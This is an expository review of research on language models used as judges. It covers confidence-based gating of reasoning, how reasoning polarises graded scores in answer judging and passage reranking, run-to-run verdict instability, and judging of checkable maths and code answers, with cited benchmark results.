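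Confidence also doesn't measure how hard an item is for judges in general. Bao and colleagues defined a mathematics problem's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong. The model's uncertainty about its next token, averaged over the whole solution, correlated only weakly with difficulty, at about 0.25. The correlation was stronger, about 0.55, for how often the model's answer changed when the researchers reworded the problem. The first token of a verdict may behave differently from the average token of a solution, but it is safest to assume that low confidence reflects only the judge that reports it.

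### The Fast-Slow rule

The Fast-Slow judge, the Qwen3-8B model trained to work in both modes, uses two measures. The first is the gap |P(A) − P(B)|. The second tracks whether the model gives probability to tokens other than A and B. Wu and colleagues take the 20 most probable of those other tokens and average their negative log-probabilities. The average is high when these tokens have almost no probability and falls as they gain more.

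Each threshold is the average of its measure over the training items the judge got right. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the thresholds are 0.642 for the gap (roughly an 82–18 split between the verdicts) and 15.1 for leakage. The published rule starts reasoning only when both measures fall below their thresholds. Otherwise the system "exits early" and keeps the quick verdict.

The published results don't fit that rule. A system that reasons only when both measures are low should reason less often than one that relies on a single measure, and so save more tokens. Instead, the combined rule saved fewer tokens than either measure alone, on all three benchmarks and for both model sizes. On RewardBench, the larger judge saved 39% of its tokens with both measures, 58% with the gap alone and 43% with leakage alone. If the single-measure runs used the same thresholds, the system probably reasoned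 whenever either measure was low.

Whichever rule the system followed, it exited early on 5,687 of 14,632 items (38.9%). The quick verdict was right on 96.2% of these and wrong on 214. Reasoning would have fixed 64 of those errors. Across all items, reasoning could fix 1,523 of the quick verdict's errors, and the system reasoned on 1,459 of them (95.8%).

That total of 1,523 is the smaller of the paper's two counts of fixed verdicts. The outcome table adds to 1,803, and the appendix contains no explanation for the difference.

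Switching between modes barely changed accuracy compared with always reasoning. The larger judge's accuracy rose by 0.57 points on JudgeBench (four verdicts out of 700) and by 0.09 on RewardBench, but fell by 0.34 on RM-Bench. The smaller judge's accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.14 points on each benchmark. Switching did save time, cutting the average per item from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. On JudgeBench, the average fell only from 32.1 to 29.0 seconds because the system exited early on just 59 items.

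### Other confidence gates

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that writes a first verdict, reflects, and then writes a final verdict. Unlike the Fast-Slow judge, it has its first verdict in context while it reflects, so a changed verdict is a revision of the first. To keep the judge from repeating its first verdict, the researchers used every training pair twice, once with A filled in as the first verdict and once with B. They rewarded only the final verdict.

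The gate skips reflection when the log ratio is 5 or more, a strict threshold equivalent to a probability of about 99.3% for the favoured verdict. Even so, the gated judge did worse than the same judge reflecting on every item, with 92.4% against 92.8% on RewardBench, 81.9% against 84.2% on RM-Bench and 69.1% against 71.6% on JudgeBench. The version that always reflects averaged 82.9%, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. The gated version averaged 81.1%, and the version that never reflects averaged 76.8%.

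These gaps mean that reflection helped on balance even on verdicts the judge had given with more than 99% confidence. One possible reason is that the judge's probabilities were too extreme. Training made the judge less confident overall, so a threshold chosen before training may not suit the trained model.

Zhu and colleagues also write that reflection improved every version of their judge on every benchmark, but their results include two exceptions, both on RewardBench. A version trained without the filled-in first verdicts fell from 91.2% to 90.0% when it reflected, though it rose from 62.9% to 74.2% on JudgeBench. The other version fell from 90.6% to 90.5%. The larger loss is what the break-even formula would predict for a judge that starts with high accuracy and changes too many right verdicts to wrong ones.

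A near-tie between A and B can mean that the answers are about equally good or that the judge is unfamiliar with this kind of question. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a stronger judge can help with unfamiliar questions but will add little when people themselves would disagree. Their reward model therefore estimates how far each pair lies from its training data, ignoring the size of the gap between A and B, and the system sends the most distant pairs to a separate reasoning judge, DeepSeek-R1.

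Routing pairs this way beat sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. At its best setting, the system scored 91.6% on RewardBench and 81.9% on RM-Bench in Wu and colleagues' comparison. On RM-Bench's hard pairs it scored 65.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 78.9% in Xu and colleagues' tests, so the router left many correctable errors in place. None of these papers compares distance from the training data with the simple gap on the same judge, although their argument depends on that comparison.

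Li and colleagues use the probability Jev gives its favoured answer to decide which pairs to send to GPT-6. Jev judges each pair with the answers in both orders, and the system averages the two results. If the favoured answer's average probability is at least 0.9, the system accepts Jev's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing that verdict. The researchers fixed the method for choosing this threshold before looking at their 1,610 test pairs. The combined system scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. It sent 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of those Jev had judged incorrectly.

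The extra accuracy came entirely from RewardBench, where the system beat GPT-6 by 1.3 points. On JudgeBench it was 0.7 points behind, within the margin of error. Some of the RewardBench gain may come from wrong labels. When a member of the team checked 29 RewardBench disagreements between Jev and GPT-6 without knowing which judge had given which answer, GPT-6 was right on 17 and Jev on 5. In a live rerun on 510 of the same test pairs, the system was 0.6 points behind GPT-6, again within the margin of error.

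| | What the gate reads | Threshold | Who judges unsure items | Accuracy compared with using the slower judge every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | Gap and leakage | 0.642 and 15.1 | Same judge, reasoning | RewardBench +0.1, RM-Bench −0.3, JudgeBench +0.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Log ratio | 5 | Same judge, reflecting | RewardBench −0.4, RM-Bench −2.3, JudgeBench −2.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Distance from training data | Set by the budget | DeepSeek-R1 | Hard RM-Bench pairs −13.6 |
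| Li and colleagues | Larger probability, both orders | 0.9 | GPT-6 Astra | RewardBench +1.3, JudgeBench −0.7 |

Only the first two rows compare the same judge with and without extra reasoning. In the other two, a stronger model replaces the judge, so a changed verdict may reflect that model's knowledge as much as its reasoning.

A threshold that works on one set of items can fail on another. To stay within half a percentage point of GPT-6's accuracy, the system built on Jev did not have to send GPT-6 any RewardBench pairs, but it had to send 90% of the JudgeBench pairs. Li and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the threshold on about 100 labelled items from the user's own task. In their simulations, choosing the cheapest threshold that appeared to lose no more than two points of accuracy led to a larger loss on new pairs 40% to 50% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimated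 loss reduced that risk to about 5%.

With this more cautious method, the combined system matched GPT-6's 90.2% accuracy on two new sets of pairs where Jev was weak. But it had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee.

### Does low confidence mean that reasoning will help?

Quick verdicts given with low confidence are less stable. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight models that, like Jev, return probabilities without writing text. The researchers added cues that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. In most of the tests, these cues flipped 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9.

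In a regression that allowed for differences between models, tests and items, each 0.1 increase in probability, such as from 0.6 to 0.7, roughly halved the odds of a flip (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.48). The same increase is 0.2 on the |P(A) − P(B)| scale, because raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount.

Two kinds of cue biased judges against the better answer strongly enough to flip even confident verdicts. One was an added fake citation, and the other was an emotional tone. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered the typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

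The study can't test whether reasoning, too, mostly overturns unsure verdicts, because these models write no reasoning. Reasoning may have a different effect from a cue, since it changes what the judge does with the text without changing the text itself.

A more basic objection to using confidence as a warning of harmful overthinking is that confidence predicts whether the quick verdict is right (*a* in the net-effect formula), but whether to reason also depends on how often reasoning would fix a wrong verdict (*f*) and break a right one (*b*). A judge could be unsure about a group of items, get 60% of them right with quick verdicts, and still lose accuracy by reasoning if it reasons badly about them.

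Something like this happened to the smaller Fast-Slow judge on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, where reasoning lowered its score by 5.6 points. Ideally, the confidence rule would have kept the quick verdicts. But the judge was usually unsure on these questions, so the system kept the quick verdict on only 8.7% of them and scored 57.7%, no better than the 58.0% from always reasoning. The judge's low confidence was justified, since many of its quick verdicts were wrong, but reasoning produced even more wrong verdicts.

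None of these studies reports how often reasoning breaks right verdicts at different levels of confidence, but the Fast-Slow results allow an estimate for two groups, the early exits and the rest. The switched system keeps the quick verdict on early exits and otherwise does the same as always reasoning. Compared with always reasoning, the change in its number of right verdicts therefore equals the broken verdicts it avoids minus the fixes it misses. On RM-Bench, the switched system had 27 fewer right verdicts than always reasoning and missed 46 fixes, so it must have avoided about 19 broken verdicts. The same calculation gives about 23 avoided on RewardBench and 4 on JudgeBench.

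| | Early exits (confident) | Sent to reasoning (less confident) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 5,687 | 8,945 |
| Quick accuracy | 96% | about 74% |
| Wrong verdicts that reasoning fixes | 30% | about 62% |
| Right verdicts that reasoning breaks | about 0.8% | about 8% |
| Net effect of reasoning | about +0.3 points | about +10 points |

The second column uses the smaller, more plausible totals for verdicts that reasoning corrected. With the larger totals, reasoning changes about 12% of the correct verdicts in that column to incorrect ones, and the net effect is almost the same.

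For this judge, reasoning was roughly ten times as likely to turn a right verdict into a wrong one when the judge was less confident. Reasoning also helped most on those less confident items, where it corrected far more verdicts than it made wrong. On the confident items, it would have corrected 64 verdicts and made about 46 wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Skipping reasoning on the confident items saved time with almost no loss of accuracy, but it prevented very little overthinking, because more than nine in ten of the verdicts made wrong by reasoning were among the items sent to reasoning.

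Random variation, which is greatest near a tie, probably explains part of the contrast. Two groups are also too few to show where the best threshold lies. The judge that Zhu and colleagues trained gained from reflecting on its most confident verdicts, so the near-zero effect on early exits may not hold for other judges.

Passing Jev's items to GPT-6 produced a similar pattern. Jev gave 214 verdicts with a probability below 0.6, and 118 of them were right. GPT-6 corrected 63 of the 96 wrong ones, but its overall accuracy on these items implies that it got about 32 of the 118 that Jev had judged correctly wrong. Where Jev's probability was 1.0, one judge was right and the other wrong on only 2 of 2,332 items.

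Very low confidence can also mark items that no model gets right. When Bao and colleagues replaced the answers of two small models with those of GPT-5.4, accuracy rose by 46 points on the second-hardest of four groups of questions but by only 33 on the hardest. They then sent only questions of moderate uncertainty to a stronger model, GPT-5.5. This beat the best alternative in all four tests, but by less than one point in three of them.

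### Confident mistakes

A confidence gate skips reasoning when the judge is already confident, so it leaves high-confidence mistakes in place. This lowers accuracy only when reasoning would have corrected them.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had judges grade essays, chatbot dialogues and other texts against written criteria, most of them on scales with several levels. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all, and compared them with three language models' answers on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). The expected share would have been 50.3% if their errors were unrelated to Jev's.

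More reasoning made little difference. The first runs used the providers' default settings, which meant medium effort for two of the three models. At high effort, the models repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors, and more expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8%. All of these judges reasoned to some extent, so the study can't show whether they would have made the same mistakes without reasoning.

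Some of these "errors" may be arguable. In the datasets where several people rated each item, the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items. Rao and Callison-Burch also raise the possibility that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. A judge can't work out an unstated convention by reasoning for longer, which may be why reasoning fixed so few errors here. It would have fixed 30% of the Fast-Slow judge's errors on early exits, but those benchmarks mostly have a clearer right answer.

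Shared mistakes limit how much a second judge can add. Some systems started with Jev and passed its low-confidence items to one of the three language models, using thresholds chosen on separate data. These systems beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 points, and on six of nine datasets they did worse than that judge. However, on seven of the nine datasets, such a system matched the best language model for less than half the price.

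A reasoning judge would catch other confident mistakes. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, 7.9% of Jev's verdicts with a probability of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% on easy pairs. Style affected GPT-6 much less, so accepting Jev's confident verdicts on the hard pairs lowered the combined system's accuracy by a full point. Li and colleagues found that raising the threshold to 0.99 would have recovered that point, but only by passing 76% of the hard pairs to GPT-6.

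## Close comparisons and graded scores

A judge's probabilities can be close because the two answers are about equally good. Suppose someone asks how to boil an egg, and both answers are correct, clear and equally long. Any judge can follow the question, but even a perfectly informed one would end up near 50–50. By contrast, two long proofs, one of them invalid, differ greatly in quality but take a lot of work to tell apart. A small *quality gap* is therefore different from a hard task or an unsure judge.

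The distinction matters because systems that switch to reasoning when the probabilities are close will also do so on near-ties, where there may be no mistake to correct. Reasoning can make those judgments worse by removing the information that the answers were close and which one was slightly ahead.

### How reasoning sharpens a score

Suppose a judge scores each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 9. Without reasoning, it gives each of the nine scores a probability. The *mode* is the most probable score, which the judge normally prints. The *mean* is the average of all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities.

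In this invented example, answer A is slightly better than answer B:

| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, quick | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7 | 7.30 |
| B, quick | 40% | 50% | 10% | 7 | 6.70 |
| A, after reasoning | 1% | 97% | 2% | 7 | 7.01 |
| B, after reasoning | 2% | 97% | 1% | 7 | 6.99 |

The two answers tie on the mode, but the mean of the quick scores puts A clearly ahead, by 0.60 points. After reasoning, A's lead on the mean shrinks to 0.02 points, and a small change in the wording of the trace could reverse it.

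The probabilities narrow because the judge writes only one of the many traces it could have written. One trace about answer A might dwell on a missing detail and argue for a 7, and another might praise its clarity and argue for an 8. Once the trace has argued for a 7, the judge is almost certain to print 7. The judge's overall probability for a score is an average over all the possible traces:

P(score) = sum over traces of P(trace) × P(score given that trace)

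A single run shows the last factor for only one trace. The judge's uncertainty now appears as differences between runs instead of as a spread of probability within one run.

Reasoning can also reverse the order. Suppose the reasoning traces lead to each score as often as the quick probabilities in the table suggest. If each answer were then scored once with reasoning, A would score higher than B 56% of the time, tie 33% of the time and score lower 11% of the time. Using the mean of the quick scores, A would rank higher every time.

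### Mean against mode

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on GPT-4o and three small open models. The judges used three formats: scoring each answer separately, scoring both in one prompt, and naming the better one. In each format, they gave a verdict either immediately or after writing a short explanation. The test pairs came from RewardBench and from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human ratings. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point.

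The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, where a case is one combination of judge, format, prompt and test set. In the two scoring formats, judges did better without written reasoning than with it in 30 of 40 cases when the researchers used the mean. The three small models account for 24 of those 30 cases. GPT-4o did better without reasoning in six of its ten cases, worse in three and the same in one.

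The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when the judge scored each answer separately.

| Judge | Reasoning, mode | Reasoning, mean | No reasoning, mode | No reasoning, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the mode. This fits the idea that reasoning discards graded information, since only the mean uses that information. As expected, reasoning also narrowed the spread of the scores. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score for an answer was about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it.

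However, reasoning didn't make the judges print identical scores more often. GPT-4o's modes tied on 13% of pairs with reasoning and 17% without, and Llama's on 27% and 35%. Reasoning did leave less information for separating the tied pairs. When the modes tied, the mean was 64% accurate with reasoning and 72% without for GPT-4o, and 60% and 69% for Llama. A user who reads only the printed score therefore gains little by switching reasoning off, and with GPT-4o loses about a point of accuracy.

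The result for GPT-4o also depends on the scale. When Wang and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's mean score was more accurate with reasoning than without (87.4% vs. 86.7% on RewardBench and 84.8% vs. 82.9% on MT-Bench). One likely reason is that OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which left out about a tenth of the total probability when GPT-4o didn't reason and less than 1% when it did.

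The "reasoning" in this study was a short explanation, prompted in one way per format, from models that predate today's long-reasoning judges. The researchers also didn't sort the pairs by quality gap, so the tied pairs are only a rough stand-in for close ones. Even so, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole distribution usually outperforms taking the single most likely score.

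### Ranking passages by relevance

The most direct tests of the mechanism come from search. A search system first fetches perhaps 100 passages with a fast method, and a *reranker* then reorders them by relevance. A *pointwise* reranker reads the query with one passage at a time and answers "true" (relevant) or "false". The system uses the probability of "true" as the passage's score and sorts the passages by score. Many passages are partly relevant, so a good order depends on scores between 0 and 1.

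Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on the same 386,000 query–passage pairs. One version learned to answer immediately, and the other learned from examples produced by DeepSeek-R1 to write out its reasoning first. The researchers also ran the reasoning version with its reasoning switched off, by filling in a single sentence saying it had finished thinking. Comparing the reasoning version with and without its reasoning keeps both the training and the data the same.

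*Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the matched training with newer Qwen3 models and added *listwise* rerankers, which read all the candidates together and write out an order. Its pointwise models learned from the same pairs as Jedidi and colleagues' models, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Both studies measured how well the models ordered the top ten results, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives more weight to higher positions. MS MARCO consists of web searches, BEIR is a mixed set of search tasks, and BRIGHT has queries that take some reasoning to match with the right passage. These are the results for pointwise rerankers, with the largest of the three Qwen2.5 models:

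| Model | Test | Trained to answer directly | Trained to reason | Trained to reason, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MS MARCO | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BRIGHT | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | BRIGHT | 25.5 | 16.5 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | BRIGHT | 26.8 | 20.7 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | BEIR | 45.4 | 40.1 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | BEIR | 43.7 | 39.3 | – |

The two studies' BRIGHT figures aren't comparable because Jedidi and colleagues fetched their passages using queries expanded by GPT-4, so their starting order already scored 27.0. Their two smaller models made this order worse with or without reasoning, so only the 7-billion-parameter results on BRIGHT are very informative. In the Qwen3 tests, the starting order scored 14.5, and every model improved on it.

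Switching off the reasoning improved the scores of all three Qwen2.5 models on MS MARCO by 0.5 to 1.4 points. On BRIGHT, it raised the largest model's score by 3 points but lowered the smallest model's by 4.

The scores were polarised, as expected from the mechanism. On one MS MARCO test set, the 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9. The reasoning model gave almost no passages a score in that range, but with its reasoning switched off the share rose to 21.4%. For a query about how to help a jammed finger, one passage compared jammed and broken fingers and mentioned in passing that a splint can treat both. The reasoning model's trace described the passage as "somewhat relevant", but its final answer was "true" and its score was 0.999. The direct model gave the same passage 0.374.

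Poor judgment about relevance can't explain the loss. On four of the five MS MARCO test sets, the reasoning model was better at classifying passages as relevant or not with its reasoning on than off, but it ranked them worse. Lu and colleagues also found this pattern. On pools with two irrelevant passages for each relevant one, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy from 62.7% to 67.5%, but its rankings were worse.

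This is partly because false positives increased. On MS MARCO, the reasoning version of the 8-billion-parameter model recognised 35.9% of the relevant passages, compared with 25.5% for the direct version, but it also accepted 14.5% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 5.8%. If 5 of 100 candidates were relevant, the reasoning model would accept about 2 relevant passages and 14 irrelevant ones at these rates, and the direct model about 1 and 6. The reasoning model's scores were also less reliable as probabilities. They differed from the actual share of relevant passages by 0.141 on average, compared with 0.106 for the direct model.

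To test whether the loss comes from relying on a single trace, Jedidi and colleagues then ran the reasoning model eight times on each passage and averaged the scores. About 20% of the scores now fell between 0.1 and 0.9, and the ranking score rose from 57.4 to 59.2 on MS MARCO and from 27.8 to 30.7 on BRIGHT. This closed nearly all of the gap to the direct model on BRIGHT but only about a third of it on MS MARCO, where the direct model was also the better classifier. Averaging recovers graded information because different traces reach different verdicts, but it takes eight times as much reasoning.

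The one consistent exception was AoPS, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the reasoning model ranked passages better at all three sizes, although every score was below 6. In the Qwen3 tests, reasoning improved the AoPS score with the smaller model (8.9 against 7.2) but lowered it with the larger one (9.3 against 12.0), so mathematics is not a reliable exception.

The true-or-false format may cause much of the damage. A model that concludes in its reasoning that a passage is partly relevant can't give that as its final answer. Jedidi and colleagues suggest training on graded labels instead, and one prompt in *Beyond Polarization* (2026) has the model give a relevance score from 0 to 4 before its true-or-false answer.

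### From passages to answers

Scoring passages is much like scoring answers one at a time. In both cases, a model scores each text against a request, and the system compares scores from separate readings. If reasoning pushes two scores to 0.999, they provide almost no basis for ranking one text above the other.

Pairwise choice is less vulnerable because the judge sees both answers together and only has to name the better one. A probability of 0.999 for A is overconfident if the answers are close, but it still indicates which answer the judge prefers. Lu and colleagues' results fit this. Reasoning lowered their rerankers' average scores by no more than 2 points when the rerankers read all the candidates together, compared with 4 to 9 points for pointwise ranking.

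Reasoning helped the small judges in the study by Wang and colleagues when they had to name the better answer. Using the mean, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.2% on RewardBench with reasoning and 68.6% without. Prometheus-2-7B scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with reasoning and 33.4% without, which is far worse than guessing and suggests that the format had failed. Without reasoning, GPT-4o did slightly better on RewardBench (90.5%, versus 88.6% with reasoning) and slightly worse on MT-Bench (85.9%, versus 87.3%).

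Polarisation still occurred in pairwise choice. Swapping the order of the two answers changed GPT-4o's probabilities by about 0.09 on average, with or without reasoning, but the average squared change was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. Because each change is between 0 and 1, the average change and the average squared change are nearly equal only if almost every change is close to 0 or 1. So with reasoning, GPT-4o completely reversed its verdict on roughly one pair in twelve and hardly moved on the rest. Without reasoning, more of the change came from partial shifts.

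Relevance also differs from answer quality. Most of the passages a search system fetches are irrelevant, so false positives do more harm in search than when a judge must choose between two answers. And a passage can be relevant without being correct, so a reranker has less to gain from checking facts or calculations. We therefore can't use the size of the loss in search to estimate how much worse reasoning would make a judge of answers.

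The closest equivalent among judging tasks is *best-of-n selection*, in which a model writes several answers to one prompt and a judge picks the best. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave identical scores to 67% of the pairs, while the reference labels tied on 16%. Picking the top-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick.

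GPT-5 could often tell the tied answers apart when it compared them directly. Landesberg collected 3,662 pairs that had identical scores even though the reference labels favoured one answer. GPT-5 picked a winner in 98% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Across a wider set of 7,000 pairs, accuracy rose from 66% for the smallest quality gaps to 94% for the largest. Rescaling the original scores didn't help, because two answers with the same score stay tied after rescaling.

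But direct comparison isn't always better. In a stricter test that counted the tokens used, comparing every pair among four answers did worse than scoring them separately. Landesberg also didn't vary the amount of reasoning or calculate the mean of GPT-5's score distribution. The ties show how much a printed score can hide, but they can't be attributed to reasoning.

### Close verdicts change by themselves

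Verdicts also vary most from run to run on close pairs, so these pairs can easily produce false evidence of harmful overthinking. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation on 29 pairs of good answers chosen to be close in quality. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's most common verdict. The figure was above 20% for 28% of the questions and reached 56% for one, which was possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

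The average scores confirm that the answers were close, with a typical gap of 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still usually named a winner, and on many questions they named the same one nearly every time, with a median flip rate of 4% to 6%. A stable preference for one answer therefore doesn't mean it is much better.

Some of the flips were probably caused by the order of the answers rather than chance. Yagubyan randomised that order between trials, and GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the answer shown first on 21 of the 29 questions. On average, it took 11 trials for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

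In its main experiment, *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran four judges ten times each on the same material, with the order fixed and the temperature at zero. Each judge wrote an explanation before giving a verdict. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, two runs disagreed on about 5% of comparisons. The verdict changed at least once on only about 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

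The two studies' headline figures aren't directly comparable, because Yagubyan's rate is the share of verdicts that go against the majority, while this one is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If 14% of the verdicts on an item go against the majority, two randomly chosen runs will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

With 40% disagreement, about half of the changes would go from right to wrong, ignoring ties, so chance alone could make about 20% of the wavering items look like broken verdicts. These items may not be close in quality, though. The study identified them by their changing verdicts, which an ambiguous prompt could also cause.

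How often two runs disagree depends heavily on the judge. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons in one benchmark, while two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 9.7% in another. Overall results were much steadier than individual verdicts. None of the ten models being judged went from beating the baseline model to losing to it between runs of the same judge.

Reasoning can also make a judge more stable. On the hard set in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the stability of one weaker judge, Qwen3-30B, worsened by 52% without reasoning. A weak judge's verdicts may be so noisy without reasoning that even one line of argument makes them more stable.

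The evidence that reasoning harms close comparisons between answers is therefore indirect. Wang and colleagues varied the reasoning but didn't sort the pairs by quality gap, which Landesberg did without varying the reasoning. A direct test would vary the reasoning on pairs with known quality gaps, with repeated runs at each reasoning setting.

### Close in wording, far apart in correctness

Some pairs look close only because the answers are worded alike. Suppose two answers explain how $1,000 grows at 5% a year for three years. They use the same formula and nearly the same sentences, but the first gives $1,157.63 and the second gives $1,102.50, which is the amount after two years. A quick verdict might be close to 50–50. A judge that works through the calculation will find the mistake and should then put almost all its probability on the first answer.

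Here the sharpening is an improvement, because the judge's uncertainty came from not having checked. But if two explanations of how to boil an egg are equally good, no check would show that one is better, and a judge that ends its reasoning nearly certain has probably exaggerated a minor difference.

Reasoning helped Wu and colleagues' judges on RM-Bench, where many wrong answers contain only a subtle error. It also made the small Qwen3 judges in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* about ten points more accurate on RewardBench, which includes many mathematics and coding pairs.

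Wang and colleagues found less consistent results on RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs. Reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3% when it had to name the better answer. When it scored the answers separately, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2%, using the mean in both cases. If the judge had been checking the work, reasoning should have helped in both formats. Part of the explanation may be the boxed results in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which a judge can reward in a quick score without checking the work.

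## Tasks with checkable answers

A reasoning judge can check mathematics and code by redoing a calculation or tracing through a program, instead of relying on how convincing an answer sounds. Two 2026 studies reached opposite results on whether reasoning helps in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains from reasoning in mathematics and coding. In *SLMJury*, most judges marked mathematics more accurately with a ten-token verdict than after long reasoning. The likely explanation is that the prompts in *SLMJury* included the correct answer and those in Zhang and colleagues' study did not, but neither study tested this.

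### Judges that must check the work

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges, with reasoning on and off. The test pairs came from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, a newer set that also covers factual accuracy and precise instruction following. The judge saw a question and two answers, but no correct solution. Across all the evaluation data, reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest.

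Judges gained the most accuracy for the extra tokens in mathematics and coding, while in safety and knowledge they gained little and sometimes lost accuracy. The paper plots these gains by domain but doesn't list the values, and its appendix gives only the number of pairs in each domain. JudgeBench has only 73 coding pairs and 90 mathematics pairs, so a single coding pair changes the coding score by 1.4 points. RewardBench gives more reliable estimates because it has 984 coding pairs, 447 mathematics pairs and 740 safety pairs.

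*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* lists figures by category for small Qwen3 judges on RewardBench, also without a reference answer. In the Reasoning category (mathematics and code), thinking raised accuracy by 18.8 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter judge, 21.1 for the 1.7-billion one and 19.0 for the 4-billion one (or about 15, using the paper's other set of figures for that judge). In Safety, the gains were 0.3, 0.1 and 3.5 points. In the multilingual test of the 4-billion-parameter judge, thinking raised the Reasoning score in all 23 languages, by 20.3 points on average, and the Safety score in 22 of them, by 4.4 points on average.

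Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the judge reached a better verdict by checking the calculation. The problem depended on how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor of 7, so the count is eight. Answer B missed that second factor. Without the reasoning mode, the judge preferred B because B's explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge did the count itself and chose A.

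Recalculating helps less when the judge lacks a fact. Half of JudgeBench is college-level multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry, and a judge that never learned the relevant rule can't derive it by thinking longer. This may be why knowledge questions gained so little, and why Wu and colleagues' smaller judge lost 5.6 points on them. Safety judgments depend on a policy, which the judge may not know either. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, written criteria for a good refusal raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's Safety accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3% without thinking, while thinking without the criteria raised it to only 87.7%.

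*Multi-Crit* (2025) also found that thinking improved judgments of checkable reasoning more than judgments of open-ended writing, this time in judges that read images as well as text. This held for both the InternVL3.5 family, whose thinking mode users can switch off, and the Qwen3-VL family, which has separate thinking and non-thinking versions.

### Judges that see the correct answer

*SLMJury* tested 16 open models as judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families. Two "student" models answered 32,412 questions from eight datasets, and each judge marked the resulting 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect. Three datasets cover mathematics (GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH) and two cover school science (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge). The other three, the "general" tasks, involve choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene (HellaSwag), working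 out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to (WinoGrande), and avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

Each judge marked the answers with both the 10-token and the 8,192-token budget. Three models always reason and used up the ten tokens before reaching a verdict, so 13 judges have results for both budgets. The correct verdict came from a program that extracted the student's final answer and compared it with the answer key.

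Every prompt included a reference answer, which was a worked solution in mathematics and just the letter of the right option elsewhere. Both the quick and the reasoned prompts told the judge to consider only the student's final answer, not the steps. The judge therefore only had to find that answer and decide whether it matched the reference, without solving the problem itself.

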